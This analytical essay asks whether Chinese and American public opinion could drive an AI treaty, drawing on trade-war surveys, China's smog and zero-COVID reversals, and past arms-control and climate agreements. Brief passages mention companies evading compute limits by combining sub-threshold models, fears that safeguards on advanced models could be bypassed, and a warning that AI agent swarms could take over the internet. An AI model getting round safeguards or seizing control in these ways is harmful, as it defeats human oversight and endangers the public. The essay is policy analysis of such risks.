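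Chinese citizens also weigh the economic costs of confrontation. *Harnessing the Masses*, a dissertation on Chinese opinion in international conflicts, found that popular nationalism reduced imports and direct investment from Japan during the 2012 dispute over the Diaoyu Islands. It concludes that support for hawkish policies can decline, which gives leaders a reason to back down. Public opinion can therefore encourage compromise, but only once a conflict has become expensive.

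### How Chinese and Americans judge an end to the trade war

The closest evidence on cooperation with the United States comes from Quek and Yeung's experiments on the trade war. In April and May 2023 they surveyed 1,601 people in China and 1,913 in the United States. Respondents read a scenario, set in 2025, about a trade war that was costly to both countries. In it, one government, chosen at random, removed tariffs on $100 billion of the other's goods. The other removed tariffs on $150 billion, $100 billion or $50 billion of goods in return, or refused to remove any. Respondents then said whether they approved of how their own country had handled the situation.

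| Who approved, and who moved first | No tariffs removed in return | $50 billion | $100 billion | $150 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, after an American first move | 70% | 84% | 77% | 79% |
| Chinese, after a Chinese first move | 63% | 67% | 76% | 76% |
| Americans, after a Chinese first move | 45% | 69% | 72% | 67% |
| Americans, after an American first move | 60% | 63% | 79% | 77% |

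Judging by the table, the Chinese public would probably allow its government to make concessions. Large majorities approved when the government answered an American concession with one of its own, even a larger one. Most also approved when China made the first concession, though the majority was smaller if the Americans returned only half as much or nothing.

The survey is weaker evidence that the Chinese public would demand cooperation. When China refused to reciprocate an American concession, 70% of Chinese respondents still approved. 77% approved of an equal response, but that difference could be due to chance. Significantly more approved of a partial response (84%) or a more-than-equal one (79%) than of a refusal. American approval fell to 45% when the United States refused, so an American president would have more to lose by turning down an offer.

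Quek and Yeung found that most of the preference for returning a concession came from people who did not consider their country superior to others. Nationalists in both countries mostly approved whatever their government did, as did Communist Party members in China. If Beijing cares most about the views of Party members, it is therefore free to return a concession or not. Quek and Yeung made the question less sensitive by asking about the country instead of its leaders. The approval levels in China may still be too high, since list experiments suggest that people overstate their support for the government. The differences between groups are more reliable, because everyone had the same reason to be careful.

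Removing a tariff also differs from limiting AI because it makes imports cheaper and the other side can easily check that it has happened. A limit on AI training would slow an industry that many Chinese people admire, and neither public could see whether the other country was complying.

American policy can also reduce Chinese support for cooperation. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) reports survey experiments in which American protectionism made Chinese citizens less supportive of trade. Parallel experiments on technology cooperation had the same result. Some respondents wanted to retaliate against the United States in particular. American limits on chip exports might provoke a similar reaction and make an AI agreement less popular in China just as the American government was asking for one.

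### Why opinion restrains more than it pushes

These studies mainly show Chinese public opinion limiting concessions. They describe reasons leaders have to avoid looking weak and ways they can avoid blame when they compromise. None reports a case in which Chinese leaders did not want an agreement with a rival but gave way because the public did.

Part of this imbalance arises because researchers interested in war have studied islands, collisions and threats, where the public is likely to want firmness. Part of it is probably real, because a concession can make people angry, while few notice an agreement that their leaders never tried to reach. The authorities have also tolerated some anti-foreign marches, but they would see an independent movement for an AI treaty as an organisation outside the Party's control.

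Domestic policy offers better evidence that people can push the Chinese government towards something it has resisted. Two reversals stand out.

### Air pollution after 2011

In 2011 China's air quality standard did not cover PM2.5, particles small enough to penetrate deep into the lungs. The American embassy in Beijing had published hourly PM2.5 readings since 2008, and they often indicated far worse air than official reports suggested. During heavy smog that autumn, the property developer Pan Shiyi asked his followers on Weibo, a Chinese social network, whether the country should adopt a PM2.5 standard. Tens of thousands answered, and the overwhelming majority said yes. In November the environment ministry added PM2.5 to its draft standard, which the State Council approved in February 2012.

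The smog of January 2013 was worse still, with readings in Beijing more than 20 times the World Health Organization's guideline. That September the State Council ordered the region around Beijing to cut PM2.5 by about 25% by 2017. Premier Li Keqiang declared war on pollution the following March, and the air improved substantially.

The PM2.5 standard is a fairly good example of responsiveness, because people campaigned for a specific measure and the ministry then changed its draft within weeks. But the government had other reasons to act. It already wanted to use energy more efficiently and to shrink steel and coal industries that produced more than the country needed, and environmental officials stood to gain authority over more powerful ministries. Senior leaders were also exposed to Beijing's pollution. Public anger probably made the government act sooner and more forcefully on a problem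 it was already coming to see as damaging.

The government also kept control of the debate. In 2015 censors removed *Under the Dome*, a documentary about the smog, after it had attracted more than 100 million views in a few days. The policy against smog had begun with a popular demand, but by the winter of 2017 officials in northern China were working to meet targets. They banned coal heating in places where gas had not yet arrived, and some homes and schools went cold.

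### The end of zero-COVID

Under its zero-COVID policy, China tried to stop every outbreak with mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. Shanghai's lockdown in the spring of 2022 confined most of its 25 million people for about two months, and many complained online that they could not get food or medical care. In May the leadership reaffirmed the policy.

On 24 November a fire killed ten people in an apartment building in Urumqi, in the far west, and many people blamed lockdown barriers for hindering escape and rescue. Crowds gathered in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. Some protesters held up blank sheets of paper, and a few called for Xi to step down. On 7 December the government abandoned most of its testing and lockdown rules.

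The protests seem less decisive when one looks beyond those two weeks. Zero-COVID was already failing by the government's own standards before they began, and the government had relaxed its quarantine rules on 11 November. The Omicron variant was spreading faster than officials could trace it. Local governments were running short of money to pay for testing, and the economy grew by only about 3% that year, against a target of around 5.5%.

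The protests may still have affected the timing. China reopened at the start of winter, when many of its oldest people had not had a booster vaccination. A government free to choose the date would probably have waited until spring. But an outbreak that officials could no longer contain would explain the haste equally well. Anger in Shanghai had not changed the policy eight months earlier, when the leadership still thought the policy could work. Police also tracked down and detained some of the protesters, so the reversal did not mean that Beijing had accepted protest as a way to influence policy.

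In both cases people felt the harm in their daily lives, and the government had economic or administrative reasons to change course. Beijing could also act alone, though concern about smog helped prepare the way for its 2014 joint climate announcement with Washington. The fear of losing control of AI is very different because few Chinese people have experienced that danger, AI could still bring economic growth, and Beijing cannot remove the risk from American laboratories alone. Job losses from AI would be more like smog, but the government could respond to them without a foreign agreement.

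### Whether China would carry out what it signed

Even if public pressure helped produce a treaty, Chinese institutions would have to enforce it. Some treaty plans assume institutions China does not have. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful AI systems. Independent national regulators would license training, and could stop projects, prosecute individuals and dissolve companies. In China, regulators answer to the Party. In 2020 the securities regulator blocked the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, at the last minute. Central authorities had prompted it to act because they were alarmed by public criticism of financial regulation from the company's founder, Jack Ma. A regulator that follows political instructions can be very forceful, but it may stop enforcing a treaty when those instructions change.

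Local governments are another weak point. Their officials benefit from the growth, investment and prestige that a successful AI company can bring. Anhui province, for example, backs the speech-recognition company iFlytek, and Guizhou has built a data-centre industry. Officials who want to protect such companies could delay inspections or pass on misleading reports. In the early years of the clean-air plan, local governments in Hebei and Shandong similarly under-reported emissions, disabled monitors and put off enforcement. This changed only when Beijing bypassed them and sent its own inspection teams.

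Companies themselves might also evade the rules. A laboratory could train several models that each fell below the legal limit, then combine them into a more capable system. Weak internal oversight would make this easier to hide. Pinduoduo, a Chinese shopping company, built apps that exploited weaknesses in Android to collect users' data, and its own staff did not prevent it.

Public opinion would be less useful for an AI agreement than it was against smog. Chen and colleagues think higher authorities use citizens' complaints to monitor local officials. That can work when people can see a factory chimney or have failed to receive a benefit, but only a few employees would know about a secret training run, and they may have good reasons to stay silent.

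These problems would make enforcement harder but not impossible. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency work in China alongside national agencies within Party-led ministries, and civil nuclear safety there is generally considered a success. The government could also use central inspection teams or the existing Party committees inside technology companies. The largest training runs need enormous data centres, which should be easier to find than thousands of polluting factories.

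The comparisons with pollution and finance are therefore stronger evidence against a treaty that relies on independent regulators than against one that the central leadership wants to enforce. A more serious risk is that the leadership changes its mind. China has more reason to comply while it needs foreign chips and markets, and that reason may weaken as it learns to make enough advanced chips itself.

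### What would have to be true for opinion to move Beijing on AI

The Chinese public could push an unwilling government towards an agreement only if many people felt harmed by AI, as they did by smog and lockdowns. An accident or a wave of layoffs could make them feel this way. They would also have to be angry about the pace of AI development, and their anger would have to spread widely enough for leaders to fear unrest. If an American system caused the accident, many might instead demand that China develop AI faster to defend itself.

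Leaders would also have to believe that domestic measures could not satisfy the public. Banning a product, punishing a company or compensating workers would be quicker than negotiating with Washington, and would not restrict China's frontier research. Public anger would become a reason for a treaty only if the danger plainly came from both countries. In that case the leaders would probably be frightened too, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether public anger or the leaders' own fear had changed the policy.

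If Chinese leaders already wanted an agreement for their own reasons, the public would only have to tolerate it. The trade-war experiment suggests that most people would, particularly if the United States made a visible concession first. American threats, or terms that appeared to keep China permanently behind, would make them less likely to do so.

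## Past treaties that the public wanted

If public support were enough to produce a treaty, popular treaties should usually have succeeded. In *The Politics of Failure*, Graham (1989) came close to claiming that public support was enough in the United States. He compared more than 500 opinion surveys with government decisions on four arms control efforts between 1945 and 1980. He concluded that support below 50% rarely influenced decision-makers, while support of 60 to 69% could prevail over powerful officials. Support of 70 to 79% also deterred politicians from challenging the decision, and support of 80% or more overcame all opposition. He added that the outcome also depended on whether activists understood public opinion and how skilfully each side communicated.

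Graham's thresholds fit the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 fairly well, but not the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which the Senate rejected in 1999 although about 80% of the public supported it.

### Fallout and the test ban of 1963

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, according to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). In 1954 an American test in the Pacific had almost twice the expected yield, and its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* recounts that radioactive deposits were found in wheat and milk in the northern United States in 1959. Campaign groups demanded an end to testing, among them the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), which published *A Nuclear Test Ban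 Treaty Now*. In the Council for a Livable World's *Building on Our Gains for CTBT and Remembering* (2009), a former lobbyist recalls working for the treaty with Norman Cousins, SANE's co-chairman, and Senator Hubert Humphrey.

American opinion depended heavily on what the Soviet Union did. In July 1961, when both countries had suspended their tests, Gallup found that Americans approved of testing by two to one. The Soviet Union resumed that September and the United States followed. *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, 1963), published in July 1963, a week before talks opened in Moscow, reported that 73% favoured a test ban agreement and 17% opposed one. But only 47% approved without conditions, while 26% wanted safeguards such as inspections or proof that Moscow would keep its word. And 82% approved of President John F. Kennedy's decision to resume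 testing in 1961 after the Soviets had.

Sixteen percent of the public gave as their reason that they simply wanted a way to end the tests, 11% wanted to end the risk of nuclear war, and 10% mentioned fallout. Some of the 16% may also have had fallout in mind.

The two sides could not agree on a complete test ban because they disagreed about inspections. American negotiators wanted teams to visit suspicious sites in the Soviet Union, since instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. They first asked for 20 visits a year and later treated 8 to 10 as enough, and Kennedy would have considered five or six. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept two or three at most. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered that his country was "in a relatively weak position". The negotiators then left out underground tests, the only ones that required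 visits, and agreed on a text in 12 days.

American officials had suggested such a limited ban as early as 1959, but Khrushchev rejected it until the late spring of 1963. His change of mind owed little to American voters. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders, and the Soviet Union was quarrelling with China. Averell Harriman, the American negotiator, believed that Khrushchev wanted to isolate China as the one country refusing to cooperate. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and he told Harriman to find out whether the Soviets would consider joint action against China's nuclear programme. Khrushchev did not take up the idea. China never signed the treaty, and it exploded its first nuclear bomb in October 1964.

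Public opinion did more to keep the United States negotiating than to settle the terms. In 1954 President Dwight Eisenhower complained that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". Five years later his secretary of state refused to give up on a complete ban, even if the chance of Soviet agreement was only one in a hundred, because the world would blame the United States for ending the talks. Much of the opinion that worried these officials was foreign.

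The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September 1963. In *Statement by the President Following the Senate Vote* (1963), Kennedy called the result evidence of wide public support. The JFK Library credits him with persuading "a fearful public and a divided Senate", but Harris had found 73% in favour before the treaty had a text. Kennedy's harder task was to win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, whose opposition would have doomed the treaty. They agreed on condition that underground tests continued and that the government got better at detecting Soviet ones. Kennedy also assured senators in writing that the treaty would not limit his authority to use nuclear weapons. The day before the vote, senators voted 75 to 17 against a proposal by Barry Goldwater, a Republican, to make the treaty depend on the withdrawal of Soviet forces from Cuba (*Goldwater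 Ties A-Treaty to Cuba Policy*, University Daily Kansan, 1963).

The three governments that signed stopped testing in the atmosphere, which benefited public health, but they kept developing weapons through underground tests. An article in The New York Review of Books argues that the treaty looked like the peace movement's greatest triumph but ended up greatly benefiting the military. Governments under pressure over AI might similarly limit whatever alarms people most and is easiest to check, while development continues in other areas.

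### The nuclear freeze and the treaty of 1987

In 1979 the defence researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Her idea grew into the nuclear freeze campaign, which the historian Lawrence Wittner describes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. Nearly a million people rallied in New York in June 1982. That autumn, voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it. Together, the state and local referendums covered about a third of the American electorate. In five polls in 1983, an average of 72% of people supported a freeze and 20% opposed it.

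Few campaigns have shown politicians so much support, yet the nuclear freeze failed. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Republican-led Senate defeated a similar one. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, but President Ronald Reagan won re-election and never negotiated a freeze. In late 1983 the United States began deploying new missiles in Western Europe, which protesters there had tried to prevent.

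Four years later, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Wittner argues that protest had moved Reagan towards the treaty. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that the White House had seen the freeze as a threat to its weapons programme in Congress and possibly to Reagan's chances in the 1984 election. The White House set up a group of officials from several departments to win back public opinion. *The SDI, a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement* identifies this group as the Nuclear Arms Control Information Policy Group. In April 1982 Reagan also began to say that nobody could win a nuclear war. In the autumn of 1983 he told his secretary of state that, if arms control remained an issue, he might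 propose to Moscow that they abolish all nuclear weapons.

This evidence shows that the White House worried about voters, but not that it gave way to them. Officials also tried to lead public opinion. The best example is the zero option, Reagan's 1981 offer to cancel the new American missiles if Moscow scrapped its own. At a Wilson Center discussion of Wittner's work, a speaker named Riveles called the offer a ploy, saying that officials expected Moscow to refuse and hoped the refusal would win public support for deployment.

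The timing also fits Wittner's argument poorly. Protest peaked in 1982 and 1983, but the treaty came in December 1987. By then press coverage had fallen, the American movement had dwindled, and the Soviet leadership had changed.

Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, trace the INF Treaty to Soviet interests. Soviet war plans assumed that troops would advance 150 kilometres a day across Europe. Studies by a military think tank in 1968 and 1972 found that troops could not advance even 50 kilometres a day on a nuclear battlefield, and that most would die of radiation poisoning. When Gorbachev took power in 1985, he considered the arms race dangerous and ruinous for the Soviet economy. In January 1986 he announced a plan to abolish nuclear weapons. It came from the military's General Staff, which expected to keep its advantage in conventional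 forces. The INF Treaty was the part of the plan that Gorbachev managed to save.

Gorbachev also called the American Pershing II missiles in Europe "a gun pressed to our temple". This gives some support to those who credit Reagan's military build-up, as George H. W. Bush did in 1992. But Wittner notes in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that Gorbachev and his advisers denied that American strength had intimidated them. If the missiles did give Moscow a reason to sign, the protesters had been trying to stop a deployment that helped produce the treaty. At a Green Party conference in Germany soon after the breakthrough, many delegates seemed unsure what to make of it, according to a recollection in *The Nation*.

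Soviet records show that leaders did discuss public opinion. Moscow had refused to make a deal on the missiles in Europe unless Washington also agreed to limit other weapons, including the missile defences Reagan wanted to build in space. On 26 February 1987 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, decided to drop that condition. According to the notes in the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987), Yegor Ligachev argued that the Soviet Union would gain a lot in public opinion without weakening its defence. Gorbachev was worried about foreign reactions to the recently resumed Soviet nuclear tests, and called the planned announcement "our response to public opinion".

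This case has the most direct evidence of leaders discussing public opinion as they made a concession. But the opinion they discussed was foreign, especially Western European, and they thought they were giving up little. A public can therefore influence a rival government that wants its goodwill, even one that does not have to answer to its own voters. The equivalent for AI would be American opinion influencing Beijing, or Chinese opinion influencing Washington.

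The most plausible account combines these explanations. Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* describes how West European leaders pressed Washington to resume missile talks in early 1981, which divided Reagan's officials. Public pressure therefore probably helped lead Washington to propose the zero option and made it hard to withdraw the proposal once Moscow accepted, but it does not explain why Moscow accepted. Kemper, in *More Than a FREEZE*, similarly treats the movement as one force among several and warns against crediting either protest or diplomacy alone.

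Soviet citizens seem to have had little influence on the treaty. The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet public backs superpower summit* reports a telephone poll of Muscovites that the party newspaper Pravda published after the signing. Eighty-six percent rated the outcome of the summit good or very good. They were less sure of the treaty, which required Moscow to destroy almost twice as many warheads as Washington: 37% thought it would strengthen Soviet security, 43% that it would at least do no harm and 8% that it would endanger the country. A poll in a party newspaper about a treaty the leadership had already signed suggests at most that people accepted it, and cannot show that they wanted it beforehand.

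The Los Angeles Times' *Americans Look More Favorably on Soviets* reports a December 1987 poll in which 72% of Americans wanted the Senate to approve the treaty and 11% did not. Nearly one in four Republicans and independents said they would vote for a Democratic president on this issue alone if conservative Republican senators blocked the treaty. Yet by 47% to 36%, respondents thought Reagan should first have insisted on cuts in Soviet conventional forces. Many people evidently preferred a different treaty but wanted this one approved once it was the only one on offer. Within days of the poll, Bob Dole, the Senate Republican leader and a presidential candidate, endorsed the treaty after a long delay.

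The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5 in May 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*. Verification helped the treaty win approval. It provided for intrusive inspections, which the two countries had never agreed to before, according to the Office of the Historian's *Milestones*. In the December poll, people had favoured more extensive inspections in both countries by three to one.

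The leaders had also built some of the public support for the treaty through the diplomacy that produced it. The share of Americans who agreed with Reagan's description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" fell from 55% three years before the poll to 32% as Gorbachev left Washington. Approval of Reagan's handling of relations with Moscow rose from 37% in the spring of 1983 to 70% in 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Poll Finds 70% of Americans Endorse Reagan's Handling of Soviet Policy*.

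The treaty was popular but did not last. The United States accused Russia of deploying a forbidden missile, announced its withdrawal in October 2018 and let the treaty expire on 2 August 2019, the day the National Security Archive published *INF Treaty, 1987-2019*. American officials also complained that the treaty did not limit the missiles of China, which had never been a party.

### The test ban that the Senate rejected

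The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 extended the 1963 ban to underground tests. The United States and China both signed it that year. The pollster Stanley Greenberg put support among American voters at 80%, according to Lubell, who handled public affairs for the American Physical Society. The Senate nevertheless rejected the treaty on 13 October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Approval required 67 votes. The Senate had not defeated a security treaty since Versailles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*.

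The treaty's supporters had organised and cited the polls. According to the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*, Senator Byron Dorgan and campaign groups stepped up their efforts in the summer of 1999. On 20 July, nine senators from both parties held a press briefing and pointed to overwhelming public support. The same day, all 45 Democratic senators wrote to Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, to demand hearings. Lott eventually agreed to a vote at short notice, before the supporters had enough votes. Two senators, one from each party, worked privately to postpone it, but President Bill Clinton would not back down. Lubell blames White House advisers who thought they would gain either a treaty or an issue for the next election.

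Only 49% of Americans were aware of the Senate's vote on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, and 9% had heard a lot about the senators' reasons, according to a Pew Research Center survey that began two days after the vote (*Senate Test Ban Vote Little Noticed, Less Understood*, 1999). Moore's *Public Supports Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in Principle* reports that Gallup also found little awareness and doubted that Democrats could easily make the treaty an election issue.

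| View of the Senate's rejection (Pew, October 1999) | Good thing | Bad thing |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 26% | 47% |
| Had heard something of the senators' reasons | 35% | 49% |
| Had not heard their reasons | 21% | 45% |
| Democrats | 18% | 57% |
| Republicans | 37% | 37% |

Many of the 80% who supported the treaty in principle evidently did not object when the Senate killed it. Republican voters were evenly divided, so a Republican senator who voted no had little to fear from them. People who knew the arguments were somewhat more likely to approve of the rejection, although they may have followed the debate because they already had strong views. Most Americans told Pew that it was very important to hear what presidential candidates thought of the treaty, but half of them had not heard about the vote, so the issue was less salient than their answer suggests.

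Senator Roth, whose vote Joe Biden had thought worth $200,000 in advertising, lost his seat in 2000, but he was 79 and his health was a prominent issue. George W. Bush, who had opposed the treaty, won the presidency.

Unlike in 1963, elites were divided. Jeong notes that Republicans had failed to remove Clinton from office that February and were determined to deny him foreign policy successes. Six former defence secretaries urged the Senate to reject the treaty. Opponents doubted that monitors could detect small tests and that the country could rely on its weapons without testing them. Kennedy had answered similar doubts by promising that underground tests would continue, which Clinton could not do because this treaty would ban them.

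Clinton pledged to continue the American moratorium on nuclear testing, so for the time being voters kept the policy they favoured, but without a binding commitment. China has not ratified the treaty either, and nothing suggests that Chinese public opinion influenced that choice. Beijing could easily defend it by pointing out that the United States had not ratified the treaty.

### A nuclear ban without the nuclear powers

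In July 2017, 122 countries voted at the United Nations to adopt a treaty that bans nuclear weapons completely. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part. The United States, Britain and France said they did not intend to ever join. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, an alliance of activist groups that had pressed for the treaty, won the Nobel Peace Prize that year.

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons paid for YouGov polls in 2018 in Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, four NATO members that host American nuclear weapons. Roughly two thirds or more of respondents in each country wanted it to sign the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Surveys in Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, have found large majorities for joining. None of the five countries has joined. Their leaders argue that the treaty is incompatible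 with their alliances. Support might well have been lower if the pollsters had asked people whether they would give up American protection.

The Dutch government came closest to responding to public opinion. More than 40,000 people signed a petition for a national ban on nuclear weapons, and parliament then pressed the government to attend the negotiations. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to attend, and it cast the only vote against the treaty, citing its obligations to the alliance. Organised public pressure had led the government to take part in the talks but not to support the treaty. European governments in the study by Hagemann and colleagues similarly used votes in Brussels mainly to show voters where they stood.

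The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took effect in January 2021 for the countries that had ratified it, none of which had nuclear weapons. Supporters hope it will make such weapons less acceptable over time. An AI treaty could similarly attract dozens of members but none of the countries that build frontier systems.

### Climate, with the same two countries

The climate agreements are the closest parallel to an AI agreement because they needed both the United States and China to take part. When the Pew Research Center asked both publics the same question in 2015, 69% of Americans and 71% of Chinese wanted their country to limit greenhouse gas emissions as part of an international agreement. This is the best evidence of aligned opinion in any of the cases, although the question did not specify how large the limits would be. But 45% of Americans called climate change a very serious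 problem, compared with 18% of Chinese.

The breakthrough had come the year before, on 12 November 2014, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced in Beijing that the United States would cut its emissions to 26–28% below the 2005 level by 2025, and that China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. Their officials had negotiated in secret for most of the year, so neither public could have pressed for the terms.

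Each leader had his own reasons for the deal. Obama wanted a strong climate policy and needed an answer to people who called American cuts pointless while China's emissions grew. In 1997 the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that bound the United States but not developing countries. Xi's government was already trying to burn less coal because of the smog, and it wanted to sell clean technology and look like a responsible power. Its pledge also required fairly little extra effort, since many analysts expected Chinese emissions to peak around the pledged date anyway. Obama announced the deal a week after his party lost control of the Senate in the midterm elections, which suggests he was not following the latest vote.

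Public support probably made the deal safer for both men, but they would have had much the same reasons to agree if support had been 55% instead of 70%.

American domestic politics affected the form of the Paris Agreement of December 2015. Obama's negotiators opposed binding targets because they expected that the Senate would never approve them by the required two-thirds majority. In the final hours they insisted that the text say developed countries "should" cut their emissions, instead of "shall", because "shall" would have created a legal obligation. The United States and China formally joined the agreement together in September 2016, and Obama did so without a Senate vote.

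*Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2012) reports a conjoint experiment in which about 8,500 people in the United States, Britain, France and Germany chose between climate agreements that varied in cost, membership and enforcement. Cost mattered most. Each additional $10 a month for the average household reduced the chance that an American would support an agreement by 1.7 percentage points, and each additional £10 reduced it by 6.3 points in Britain. An agreement with 80 countries was about 20% more likely to win support than one with 20 countries. People also preferred independent monitoring and low penalties for countries that missed their targets.

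Almost every country joined the Paris Agreement, and it had no obvious cost to households, as the public preferred. It lacked the penalty the public wanted, and countries report their own emissions, though outside experts review the reports. The parts that matched public preferences were therefore the ones governments could easily accept. Bechtel and Scheve did not survey China, so their results cannot show whether the Chinese public wanted the same design.

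The Paris climate agreement was easy for the United States to leave. Donald Trump announced the American withdrawal in June 2017. In a Washington Post and ABC News poll that month, 59% of Americans opposed his decision and 28% supported it, though most Republicans were in favor. The withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and the United States rejoined under Joe Biden three months later. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. China remained a party throughout.

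Aligned public opinion did not protect the deal because Trump could end it and depended on Republican voters, who mostly approved of leaving or cared more about other issues. Many of the Americans who objected would have voted against him anyway. And because Obama had joined without the Senate's approval, Trump could leave without anyone's consent. A treaty approved by two-thirds of the Senate would have had support in both parties, which might have made leaving politically harder, though the INF Treaty had that support and still ended. Battaglini and Harstad's model of weak treaties fits this case well, because one American party signed an agreement that the other had no intention of keeping.

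China's record also complicates the idea that democratic opinion makes promises more reliable. China, which has no competitive elections, stayed in the Paris Agreement, while the United States left twice. The reason may be the targets more than the political systems, since Beijing had promised little that conflicted with its plans, whereas a limit on AI training would conflict with them.

### Comparing the cases

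| Condition | Test ban, 1963 | INF Treaty, 1987 | Comprehensive test ban, 1999 vote | Nuclear ban, 2017 | Climate, 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support on both sides | 73% of Americans; Soviet opinion unknown | 72% of Americans; Muscovites mostly content afterwards | About 80% of Americans; Chinese opinion unknown | Majorities in several American allies | About 70% in each country |
| Salience | High after fallout and the Cuban crisis | High in 1982–83 and at the summit | Very low | Low in most countries | Moderate in the United States, low in China except for smog |
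| Elite agreement | Enough, after concessions to the military | Broad by the time of the vote | Split by party | Nuclear-armed governments opposed | Strong in Beijing, split by party in Washington |
| Verification | Possible from outside the country | Intrusive inspections | Disputed | Disputed | Countries report on themselves |
| Organised opposition | Weapons scientists and the Republican right | A few conservative senators | Most Senate Republicans | Nuclear-armed states and NATO | Republicans and much of the fossil fuel industry |
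| A leader who wanted the deal | Kennedy and Khrushchev | Reagan and Gorbachev | Clinton, but not the Senate's leaders | None in a nuclear-armed state | Obama and Xi, but not Trump |
| Outcome | Approved 80–19; tests moved underground | Approved 93–5; ended in 2019 | Rejected 48–51 | In force without the nuclear powers | Agreed; the United States left twice |

Public support was high in all five cases, so it cannot explain why they turned out differently. Whenever rivals concluded an agreement, the leaders on both sides wanted one. What happened next seems to have depended on consensus among elites at home. Kennedy and Reagan had enough of it to win Senate approval, Clinton did not, and Obama avoided a Senate vote, which left his successor able to cancel the commitment. Verification mattered most where the military had to be reassured. The climate deal did without much verification because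 its promises were weak.

Salience has been less consistently linked to success. It was high before the test ban of 1963, but it was just as high in 1982 and 1983, when the nuclear freeze failed. It may have mattered most at ratification. Senators knew that voters were watching when they approved the INF Treaty in 1988, but had good reason to think that voters were not watching when they rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999.

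Five cases are too few to separate the effects of six conditions, particularly when several occur together. A popular leader who wants a treaty can create elite agreement, weaken the opposition and raise public support all at once. The American polls on the INF Treaty came after a successful summit, and some of the 72% were probably expressing approval of Reagan and Gorbachev.

The cases are also famous, which makes public opinion look more effective than it is. Suppose that majorities in two rival countries would have welcomed 40 agreements, but their leaders tried to negotiate only the ten they wanted themselves, and eight of those succeeded. A historian who studied the ten negotiations would find that popular agreements succeed 80% of the time. The true figure would be 20%, mostly because the leaders did not want the other 30 agreements. Historians cannot easily correct for this, because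 pollsters seldom ask about treaties that no government is considering.

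## What Washington and Beijing did about AI in 2025 and 2026

The public record of what the two governments have done about AI is detailed enough to compare with the polls, although few people can yet see the private papers that would explain their actions. In 2026, as Americans grew more alarmed, Washington and Beijing began to discuss AI risks regularly. By early December they had set up a dialogue and a way to report incidents, but had not agreed on any limit to AI development.

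### Trump's case against slowing down

Donald Trump revoked the Biden administration's directive on AI oversight at the start of his second term in January 2025, and six months later his AI Action Plan set out how to speed up innovation and reduce federal scrutiny, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. In June 2026 he signed an order that let companies decide whether the government should review their new models.

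That same month, the White House banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared people could bypass their cybersecurity safeguards. No AI safety law gave it the power to do this, so it used export controls. The ban was much stricter than anything the government later agreed with China or the AI companies.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that started a public argument about slowing AI development. He warned that within six to twelve months AI could coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He called for companies to slow down together, for democratic governments to coordinate safety standards, and for negotiations with authoritarian powers such as China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and Elon Musk of xAI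 indicated that he agreed.

Trump rejected the idea the next day. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that some regulation was needed but proposed none, and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). On 14 September he called the alarm a hoax. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" but thought losing the lead to China would threaten national security.

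A treaty that also slowed China down would partly answer this objection. Trump did not ask for one.

### What China proposed

At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, days after the American plan came out, Premier Li Qiang presented a Chinese plan for governing AI worldwide. China also proposed a new international organisation. *China pitches global AI governance group as the US goes it alone* (Cairns, 2025) reported Li's warning that controls and monopolies would make AI an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Li did not name the United States, but its limits on chip exports were an obvious target.

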